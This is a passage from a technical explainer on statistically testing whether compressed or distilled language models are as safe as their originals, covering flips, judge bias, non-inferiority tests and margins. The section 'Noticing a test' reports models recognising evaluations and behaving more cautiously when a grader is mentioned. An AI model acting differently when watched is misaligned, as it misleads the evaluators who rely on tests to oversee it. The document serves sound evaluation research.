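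The release rule also needs testing. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes planting faults in a system that handles support tickets. Removing key safety constraints cut the share of tickets handled within policy by 97 and 93 percentage points on two datasets. A subtler fault cut it by 8 and 2 points, and the release rule blocked both faulty versions. A developer of quantized models could test a release rule the same way, using a copy with weights rounded to 2 bits. They could also compare the reference model with itself to check that the rule passes an unchanged model.

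### Flips and churn

Developers have often judged a compressed model by how much of the original's average benchmark score it keeps. In October 2024 the software company Red Hat, which publishes compressed models, reported that its quantized Llama 3.1 models kept over 99% of the original average on one set of benchmarks and at least 96% on a harder set. Three months earlier, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) had argued that an average can hold steady while many individual answers change.

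Researchers compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed copies and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Across seven tests, quantization changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Of the six quantization schemes, only one, which stored weights at 8 bits, caused almost no flips. Pruning and dropping layers also caused steadily more flips while accuracy barely changed. In a safety test, a flip is a change from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and churn is the share of items that flip.

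Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a rounding error can more easily change which choice comes first. After 4-bit quantization, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

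Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, then gets 30 of those wrong and changes 53 of its wrong answers. If 26 of those 53 become right, accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.6%, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

When the reference model rarely fails, it has few unsafe answers that could become safe and offset new failures. If it fails on 4% of items and churn is 12%, at least 8% of items must have flipped to unsafe, so the failure rate must have risen by at least 4 points. In slices where the reference already fails often, improvements can offset many more new failures in the average.

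A quantized model's overall bias score can stay about the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested ten models and 50 quantized copies on 13 datasets. Where the overall score had not changed significantly, 21% of answers still flipped between biased and unbiased on a dataset of five-turn conversations, and 13–14% flipped on two multiple-choice datasets. Changes for different groups of people also cancelled out. On a test of stereotyping, biased responses from the quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Across all the models, the changes were −1.1% for short people and +1.6% for men.

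The 21% figure is less certain than the others because it depends on labels from a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. When a person checked the classifier on three other datasets, only 64% of the changes it reported were real. The multiple-choice figures don't have this problem because Hua and colleagues took each model's choice directly from its probabilities.

A flip isn't necessarily harmful, and Dutta and colleagues treat flips only as a warning that two models behave differently. Flips are useful in practice because each one identifies a pair of answers that someone can read.

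### Judge errors that differ between the models

A judge that makes mistakes equally often on both models shrinks any real difference between them but can't create one. Unequal error rates are more dangerous, and they can arise when the variant phrases its answers differently.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judge models pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic answer safer, while Command R tended to choose the one without the apology. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. A developer can avoid the order effect by having the judge label each answer separately, but this doesn't remove the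 effect of apologies.

In an invented example, both models give unsafe answers to 40 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the judge catches 95% of those answers from each model. But the variant explains its refusals at length and mentions the harmful topic, so the judge wrongly marks more of its safe answers as unsafe.

| | Reference model | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 40 | 40 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge catches | 38 (95%) | 38 (95%) |
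| Safe answers | 960 | 960 |
| Safe answers that the judge calls unsafe | 19 (2%) | 77 (8%) |
| Measured failure rate | 5.7% | 11.5% |

The variant appears twice as unsafe, although both models have a true unsafe rate of 4%. False alarms have a large effect because there are 24 times as many safe answers as unsafe ones.

Judge error can also hide a real loss of safety. Suppose the variant gives 80 unsafe answers but begins each with an apology, so the judge catches only half of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the measured unsafe rate is 5.8%, almost the same as the reference model's.

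Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If the judge catches a share *t* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the measured failure rate *m* is on average *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For the variant in the table, this is (0.115 − 0.08)/(0.95 − 0.08), or about 4%.

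The correction needs separate values of *t* and *f* for each model, and the judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

False alarm rates can be well above the 8% in the table. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human checks of 500 answers showed that the judge had called 43 of 314 safe answers unsafe (14%) but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge was correct on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Both figures are low partly because people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that error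 rates are equal across models.

To estimate *t* and *f*, reviewers who don't know which model wrote an answer should label a sample from each model. The sample should include flips, as well as items on which the judge gave both models the same verdict. If the judge passes a harmful answer because it begins with an apology, that item won't show up as a flip.

### Reading the answer

Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but a program still has to find the chosen option in the model's text. If the reference writes "B" and the variant writes a sentence that mentions both B and C, the program may fail to read only the variant's answer. Dropping unreadable answers means the models are scored on different questions. Counting them as refusals makes a model that writes gibberish look safe.

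Hua and colleagues instead scored each option by the probability that a model gave it, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities because longer options would otherwise score lower. For example, an option whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 scores the cube root of 0.02, or about 0.27. This method produces an answer for every item, but the model might write a different one for a user.

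### Sampling noise and random seeds

A model's answers can change from run to run even when the model is unchanged. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, measured this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes. The batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

*The Instability of Safety* reports that 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label over five runs at temperature 0. Some of this variation came from the judge, which gave conflicting labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical answers. Label differences between the variant and the reference therefore mean little until the developer has compared them with the differences between two runs of the reference.

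The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1.0, a single verdict matched only 90.3% of the time, and the majority verdict of three answers matched 94.8% of the time.

For variants that go through further training, the random seed is another source of noise in test results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the copies fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. A test result for one distilled or retrained model is therefore weak evidence about another made the same way, so the developer has to test the exact weights it will release.

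### Saturated and leaked tests

If both models refuse every request in a slice, the result rules out a collapse in safety but not a smaller loss. Scores near the bottom of the scale are no more useful. Red Hat found no clear signal on two hard benchmarks where even the uncompressed models scored close to random guessing.

Leaked test items are especially misleading because they can favour one model. A developer might generate a distilled student's training data from public safety prompts and later test the student on the same prompts. The student could then match or beat its teacher on the suite but refuse fewer of the harmful requests it had never seen than its teacher does. Keeping some items private and comparing results on newly written versions of the public ones would help expose this.

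### Noticing a test

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. If the reference is more cautious in tests than in ordinary use and the variant isn't, the comparison will be unfair to the variant. If the variant is better than the reference at noticing tests, it will look safer than it is.

The evidence on whether larger models are better at recognizing tests is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' internals and found that awareness grew steadily with size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Models with up to 2 billion weights did little better than chance. Above that size, training a model to follow instructions usually mattered more than making it larger.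 These results are more relevant to smaller siblings and distilled students than to quantized copies, which keep the original's size and training.

Nayan and colleagues also added different framings to harmful requests. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, average compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. It fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so awareness of a test can't be the only explanation. The choice of judge mattered here too. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed statistically significant effects when a language model judged the responses, and one did with a keyword scorer.

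Rewriting the items to sound more natural may not keep both models from recognizing a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely on a few phrases, while larger ones also use context and their memory of known benchmarks. Rewording could therefore remove the cues a small variant uses but leave some that the larger reference uses. A more useful check is to run the same items with and without a mention of grading and compare how much each model's answers shift.

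### Choosing items on a small budget

The test items that best reveal a change are those the reference model barely passes, because a small error can flip them. Hua and colleagues found that 21% of the most uncertain answers flipped on one test of stereotyping, while fewer than 2% of confident answers flipped on most datasets. A developer can find such items by running the reference model 20 times on each request and keeping, for example, those it refuses 12 to 18 times.

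If the developer chose test items based on the reference model's answers, the reference has to answer those items again for the comparison. Suppose the reference refuses a request 60% of the time, and the developer includes the request because the reference refused it. A variant that behaves identically will fail on it 40% of the time, and will then look worse than the reference if the developer reuses the original refusal.

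The developer should also choose borderline items within each slice rather than across the whole suite. In *The Instability of Safety*, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests, so selecting on instability alone would produce a suite mostly about copyright. A few easy items per slice are still worth keeping, because they take little testing and can reveal a collapse like those in Kadadekar's worst cases. The developer needs a separate random sample to estimate the average failure rate, since borderline items exaggerate churn.

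The first items to cut are those where a helpful answer would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

### Failures that nobody wrote a test for

A test suite can only reveal the kinds of failure it covers, and adding more items of the same kinds doesn't change this. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the European Union's code of practice. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Two models could therefore match on every question without having been compared on those behaviours. The finding doesn't show that nobody tests for these risks,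 because most of the questions came from general knowledge and bias tests, and developers also have private evaluations.

Adding each new failure to the test suite improves it, but many of those failures will come from the reference model, which has been tested and used more. Compression may make the variant fail on requests that the reference model has always handled well and that nobody thought to include. Finding those requests requires actively searching for failures in the variant.

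## Statistical tests of non-inferiority and equivalence

When a developer runs a paired test suite, some items usually flip in each direction. The developer then has to decide whether the variant is about as safe as the reference, or whether the test was just too small to show that it isn't. Suppose both models receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts, with these results:

| | Variant refuses | Variant answers |
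|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 936 | 24 |
| Reference answers | 16 | 24 |

The reference answers 40 prompts (4.0%) and the variant answers 48 (4.8%), so the variant's failure rate is 0.8 percentage points higher. Churn is 4% because 40 items flipped.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 flips. If the two models had the same failure rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Forty fair tosses give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when this figure is below 5%, so the difference here is not significant.

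A non-significant result does not show that the variant is as safe as the reference. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, it means only that there is no evidence of a difference, not that there is evidence of no difference. Mistaking one for the other is worse with small tests, which can miss large differences. If the developer had used 100 prompts, and 8 had flipped to answers and 2 to refusals, the failure rate would have risen by 6 points. McNemar's test would still have found no significant difference, because ten fair coin tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly 11% of the time.

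A developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass can pass almost any variant by testing it less. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in science. Some large projects counted a replication as successful if both the original study and the repeat found no significant effect, and researchers can nearly always meet that standard with a small enough sample.

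### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A better test starts from the margin, the largest worsening the developer will accept. A non-inferiority test assumes that the variant is worse by at least the margin and passes it only if the data contradict that assumption. Having little data or noisy data therefore makes it harder for the variant to pass.

For paired results, the standard error (typical random error) of the measured worsening is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of flips to unsafe answers, *c* the number of flips to safe ones and *n* the number of items. With 24 flips to unsafe answers and 16 to safe ones in 1,000 items, the measured worsening is 0.8 points and its standard error is 0.632 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above the measured value, or 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.632 = 1.84 points. The variant therefore passes at a margin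 of 2 points but fails at a margin of 1 point.

Failing at a 1-point margin means only that the data can't rule out a worsening of more than 1 point, even though the measured worsening was 0.8. The same thing happened in *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to follow policies. Four of its six sets of runs failed a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin only because 15 tasks left too much uncertainty.

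The result also depends on the error level, the chance of wrongly passing a variant that is worse by exactly the margin. The example uses 5%. Drug regulators normally use 2.5%, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the bound to 2.04 points, so the same variant would fail with a 2-point margin. A developer therefore has to fix both the margin and the error level in advance.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. One test must rule out that the variant is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. Both tests succeed at a 5% error level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.24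 to 1.84 points, so the two models are equivalent at a margin of 2 points.

A safety claim usually needs only the non-inferiority test, because a variant that gives fewer harmful answers is not a safety problem. If 16 prompts had flipped to answers and 60 to refusals, the variant's failure rate would be 4.4 points lower than the reference's. The variant would easily pass a non-inferiority test but fail TOST with a 2-point margin. The extra refusals might mean that the variant also refuses harmless requests, which the developer can check with a second non-inferiority test that counts those refusals as failures. TOST is the right test when the developer claims that the two models behave alike, for example to use the reference's failure rate as an estimate of the variant's.

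*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. In its example, an updated model's true score has fallen by 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that releases the model unless the data show unacceptable harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority rule.

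### The tests in use

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) applied these tests to a change in how a model is served. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks (experts), and an operator can speed it up by running fewer of them. Using about two thirds of the usual experts lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points. But on 472 harmful requests placed in a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0%, up from 46.6% with the usual number of experts. Of the nine models tested, two others also became significantly less safe under this jailbreak, and two became safer.

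Most of the loss of safety came from running fewer experts while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. The repair therefore ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. In a test on 889 new requests, with the analysis fixed beforehand, harmful answers were still 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points more common than with the original models. The repaired version was non-inferior for two of the three models.

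They also reran the original models with the prompts in a different order to measure how much the results varied by chance. Across 84 comparisons, the failure rate moved by up to 2.75 points. Their equivalence test required the 90% interval for the difference to lie within 3 points of zero, so an unchanged model whose failure rate moved by 2.75 points would have failed it. A developer who wants a margin close to this noise needs more prompts or several runs of each model.

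### How many items a test needs

To work out the sample size, an evaluator can score each item +1 if it flips to unsafe, −1 if it flips to safe and 0 if it doesn't flip. If the two models have the same true failure rate, these scores average zero over many items. Their variance then equals the churn, because squaring a score gives 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The average over *n* items therefore has a standard error of √(churn/*n*).

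To pass, the measured worsening has to be at least *z*<sub>α</sub> standard errors below the margin, where *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 at the 5% error level. The developer also wants an equally safe variant to have a good chance of passing, known as the power of the test. For 80% power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84, because a normally distributed result falls less than 0.84 standard errors above its true value 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to be *z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub> standard errors wide, which gives:

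*n* = ((*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × √churn / margin)²

With 4% churn, a developer needs 619 items for a 2-point margin and 2,474 for a 1-point margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. In the example with 1,000 prompts, even a variant exactly as safe as the reference would have had only a 47% chance of passing with a 1-point margin.

If the variant really is slightly worse, the test needs many more items, because the margin in the formula shrinks to the difference between the declared margin and the true worsening. If the variant is truly 0.8 points worse, as measured, the developer would need about 1,700 items for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 62,000 with a 1-point margin.

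The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 200 requests in five languages each, a change in how the variant handles one request could flip the results for all five versions. If those results always flipped together, the test would have only 200 independent items, and the upper bound would rise from 1.8 to about 3.1 points. *Stateful CARS* allowed for this by treating each of its 15 tasks as one unit, although it had 90 pairs of runs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for such grouped data, including for cases where the candidate model is attractive because it costs less.

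### Sample sizes and published claims

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) estimates typical churn from public test results. It uses 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Of these, 1,398 involve mostly community-made copies of models from 2023, and 309 involve Red Hat's copies of Llama 3.1. The median churn was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

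Most of these tests were too small to be conclusive. At a 2-point margin, Singh could certify 4.9% of the community cells and 17.2% of the Red Hat cells as equivalent. About 69% of the community cells and 78% of the Red Hat cells were neither shown to be equivalent nor significantly different.

Singh then used the churn in the atlas to calculate how many items a test needs, using the formula derived above with *z*<sub>β</sub> = 0.84 for 80% power. That value is right for a non-inferiority test but too small for TOST, which can fail in either direction. When the true difference is zero, TOST has 80% power only if each of its two tests fails 10% of the time, which requires *z*<sub>β</sub> = 1.28. Singh correctly explains in the appendix why each test uses 1.645, but leaves the power term unchanged. At the sample sizes Singh gives for TOST, the power is about 60%.

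The table shows Singh's figures for a 2-point margin at the median churn, with corrected figures for TOST:

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items for non-inferiority (Singh's figure) | Items for TOST (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
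| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All cells | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because the number required depends on churn, not difficulty. Across all the cells, treating the two models' results as independent samples would raise the requirement to 7,722 items, about four times Singh's figure. None of the eleven benchmark families in the atlas tests refusals, so a developer has to measure churn on its own safety suite before using the formula.

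The correction also affects Singh's main example, which compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K items. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, although one copy was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of items. Singh calculates that certifying them as equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 items, but with the corrected power term it would take about 3,780.

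For an audit, Singh collected 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. One was ineligible. None of the other 16 came with a margin declared in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Five came with too little information to judge whether the test was large enough.

Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten were based on tests large enough for a 2-point margin, even after the correction, so the common fault was in the reporting. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items. Singh estimated that it needed 2,010, or 1,364 if churn was at the low end of the typical range, and so did not decide whether the test was large enough. The correction raises even the low estimate to about 1,890, which means the test was too small across that whole range. All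 11 claims were about general quality, though, and a safety suite with a few hundred prompts is much less likely to be large enough.

Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

- declare a margin
- run the paired test at that margin
- report churn next to the net change
- compare the number of items used with the number required
- release the results for each item

For the example at the start, a developer would report a 2-point margin, an upper bound of 1.84 points, 4% churn and 1,000 items, with 619 required. The last line is harder to follow for safety tests because the prompts and answers may be dangerous. The developer could release only the pair of verdicts for each item, which is enough for someone else to rerun the statistics.

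### Testing many slices

A claim about slices requires a separate test for each slice. Researchers who run many tests usually divide the error level by the number of tests, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Zhang and colleagues explain why a release rule doesn't need this correction if the variant must pass in every slice.

Suppose the developer releases a variant only if it passes the test in every slice, and the variant is unacceptably worse in Korean. It can be released by mistake only if it passes the Korean test, which happens at most 5% of the time at a 5% error level. Requiring more tests can only make release less likely. The argument holds even if results in different slices are related, but it fails if the developer can release the variant after it passes in only some slices.

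Zhang and colleagues simulated 20,000 releases of a harmful model. The model was slightly worse than the margin allowed in one slice and better than the original in all the others, and each slice had 512 items. The table shows how often each rule released it:

| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured worsening is within the margin in every slice | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
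| No significant evidence of unacceptable harm in any slice | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferior in every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The second rule gets worse with more slices because it divides the error level by the number of slices. This prevents false alarms about safe models, but a harmful model must do more damage before the rule stops it. The 99.7% figure comes from a hard case, in which the loss in the harmful slice exceeded the margin by only a tenth. The rule would catch much larger losses more often.

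Requiring a pass in every slice makes a safe variant less likely to pass overall. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent slices, its chance of passing in all ten is 35%. Raising that to 80% requires a 97.8% chance in each slice. With 4% churn and a 2-point margin, that means about 1,340 items per slice, or 13,400 in total, compared with 619 for a single overall test with the same 80% chance of passing.

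Small slices can make the rule impossible to pass. In a slice of 100 Korean prompts with two flips in each direction, the measured worsening is zero but the upper bound is 3.3 points. The developer has to write more Korean prompts, justify a wider margin for Korean, or accept that the test can't support a claim about that language. Merging Korean with other languages would make the rule easier to pass, but it could hide the kind of single-language worsening that slices are meant to detect.

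### Testing many candidates

Testing several variants on the same items requires a correction. Each unsafe candidate has up to a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who tries enough of them will eventually find one that passes by luck. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an uncorrected test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, whereas compressed copies of one model would tend to pass or fail together, so the added risk would probably be smaller in practice.

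Developers who quantize a model can easily end up choosing a copy with the same safety suite they use to test it. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ copies of four models, varying only the calibration text, and compared their accuracy on two benchmarks. In five of the eight comparisons, the choice of text could reverse which method scored higher. A developer might make ten copies with different calibration text and keep whichever refuses most often on the safety suite. Part of that copy's good result is probably luck, which an ordinary test on the same suite would not account for. The same problem arises when a developer adjusts a variant that failed and retests it on the same prompts.

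The simplest solution is to keep two sets of prompts. The developer uses the first as often as necessary to choose and repair a candidate, then freezes that candidate and tests it once on the second. Alternatively, the developer can put several candidates in a fixed order before testing, test each at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. The chance of releasing an unsafe candidate is then at most 5%, because the first unsafe one in the order would have to pass its test. If no candidate passes, the developer keeps using the reference model.

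Zhang and colleagues have not yet shown that a useful update can pass their procedure on real data. They applied it to small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and no update passed, even in a second experiment where average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit, set a margin of 3 points, and used a cautious bound that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed apart from their range. With 35 items, that bound allows for a random error of about 41 points. Even with the 1,000 prompts in the running example, it would allow for 7.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the normal approximation. A guarantee that holds exactly at any sample size can therefore require many times more test items than an approximate one.

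### Choosing a margin

The result often depends on the margin chosen. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared six set-ups in pairs. Three of the 15 pairs were equivalent with a 5-point margin, and all 15 were equivalent with a 10-point margin.

The same absolute margin can be strict or lax depending on how often the reference fails. A 2-point margin allows a 20% failure rate to rise by a tenth but a 1% rate to triple. The developer could instead set a ratio, such as requiring the variant to fail at most 1.25 times as often as the reference. The table compares the two kinds of margin. Its last column assumes that churn equals the reference's failure rate, as in the running example, with a 5% error level and 80% power.

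| Reference failure rate | Highest rate with a 2-point margin | Highest rate with a ratio of 1.25 | Items needed for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 25% | about 500 |
| 4% | 6% | 5% | about 2,500 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.25% | about 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.125% | about 99,000 |

In the running example, the variant fails 1.2 times as often as the reference, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on this ratio is about 1.5. The variant still passes at an absolute margin of 2 points. A limit on the ratio is stricter when failures are uncommon, but as they become rarer, the test soon needs more prompts than a developer can write. Failures too rare to sample need other methods. When failures are common, a limit on the ratio can allow too large an increase. A developer can avoid a test that is too lenient in either case by requiring the variant to meet both an absolute margin and a limit on the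 ratio.

Drug regulators have more experience with these choices. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) that ratios are often more stable than absolute differences when events are more common in one population than another. This matters for language models too, because difficult requests usually make up a far larger share of a safety suite than of ordinary use. A 2-point rise on the suite is therefore a poor guide to the absolute rise among users, but the ratio is more likely to carry over.

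The FDA also describes a way to derive a margin from the benefit of the existing treatment. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and by at least 2.1 points after allowing for uncertainty. The agency decided that a new drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and it did.

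For a language model, the equivalent of a placebo would be the same model without safety training. Suppose that model answers 90% of harmful requests and the reference answers 4%. The benefit of safety training is then 86 points, and a variant required to keep half of it could answer 47% of harmful requests. Even requiring the variant to keep 98% would allow a rise of 1.7 points. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against assuming that when a treatment has a large effect, losing a large part of it is acceptable.

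The European draft is also more relevant to model safety because it covers trials of whether a treatment increases the risk of harm, while the FDA's guidance excludes drug safety. Under the draft, the margin in such trials should be based on how much extra risk is acceptable to patients. A developer could similarly base the margin on how many extra unsafe answers are acceptable. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month that resemble those in the test suite, a 2-percentage-point margin allows up to 2,000 more unsafe answers a month. That might be tolerable for mild insults but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, so the margin should differ between types of harm.

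The two agencies treat a product's other advantages differently. The FDA says a wider margin may be justified if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. Under the European draft, assumed advantages don't justify a wider margin at the planning stage, and the agency would weigh them separately once a trial has demonstrated them. The European approach seems better suited to a cheaper AI variant, because a developer who widens the margin to reflect the savings can no longer describe the result as a finding about safety alone.

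Developers may also be tempted to choose whatever margin their test can meet. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose between actions, fixed a 2-point margin in advance, which it says was about the smallest its paired comparisons could support. It advises a smaller margin where wrong actions could do serious harm. The European draft rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says that researchers should instead admit that a trial of feasible size can't answer the question. A developer with 300 prompts should likewise admit that the test is too small if the largest acceptable worsening is 1 point.

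### Tests that cannot detect a difference

A badly run non-inferiority trial tends to pass because careless measurement makes the two drugs look more alike. In an ordinary drug trial, the same carelessness hides the benefit that the company hopes to show. Both agencies therefore want evidence that a non-inferiority trial could have detected a difference if there had been one, a property they call assay sensitivity. For a language model, the damaged 2-bit copy used to check the release rule can provide this evidence if it fails the test.

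Errors by the judge have a similar effect. Suppose the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, with the same error rates for both models. On average, the measured worsening is then 0.93 (0.95 − 0.02) times the true worsening. Dividing the bound of 1.84 points by 0.93 gives 1.98, so the variant in the running example still narrowly passes the 2-point margin. If the judge caught only 90% of unsafe answers, the corrected bound would be 2.09 points and the variant would fail. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates would raise the bound further.

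### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report the smallest margin at which the data would pass, rather than whether a result passes at one chosen margin. Margins are hard to justify, and a pass at 2 points is of little use to someone who needs to know whether the result passes at 1.5. In the running example, the smallest passing margin is the upper bound of 1.84 points.

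If researchers repeated the procedure many times, the true worsening would be below the reported margin at least 95% of the time. Anyone whose losses grow with the worsening can use that margin to calculate an upper limit on those losses. For the service with 100,000 harmful requests a month, the limit would be 1,840 extra unsafe answers. A customer who could accept only 1,000 would know not to rely on the variant, even though it had passed the developer's test.

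Critics object that a margin taken from the data always passes on that data, so reporting it can't control the rate of false passes. One critic calculated that the same margin would pass in only half of identical repeats of the study. Koobs and Koning reply that this judges the margin as a test, when its purpose is to bound the true worsening. They think a fixed margin is suitable only when a decision depends on whether the worsening is above or below that value.

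The guarantee holds for one error level chosen in advance. In the running example, the smallest margin is 1.61 points at a 10% error level, 1.84 at 5% and 2.27 at 1%. A developer who picks the most favorable of the three after seeing them loses the guarantee, because the choice depends on the data.

Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis and is calculated so that it averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. A true hypothesis therefore produces an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. For every possible margin, they calculate an e-value against the hypothesis that the variant is worse by at least that much. For each error level α, they then report the smallest margin whose e-value is at least 1/α. Readers can pick any point on the resulting curve after seeing it, and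 the true chance of error, divided by the level they picked, will still average no more than 1. At the 5% level, the margin is usually larger than a method designed only for that level would give.

The European draft still expects conclusions to be based on a margin fixed in advance, and strongly discourages setting or changing one afterwards. The developer of a cheaper variant can declare a margin in advance and also publish the bound. Declaring the margin first prevents the developer from choosing a 2-point margin after seeing a bound of 1.84 points. Publishing the bound lets customers and regulators apply a stricter margin of their own.

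## Rare failures and distances between output distributions

Some failures, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, may be unacceptable even once in 10,000 requests. A variant that fails at that rate has a 90% chance of getting through a 1,000-prompt benchmark without failing. If the reference model fails only once in a million requests, both models will probably get perfect scores, even though the variant fails a hundred times as often.

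### What a test without failures rules out

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, its chance of passing all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

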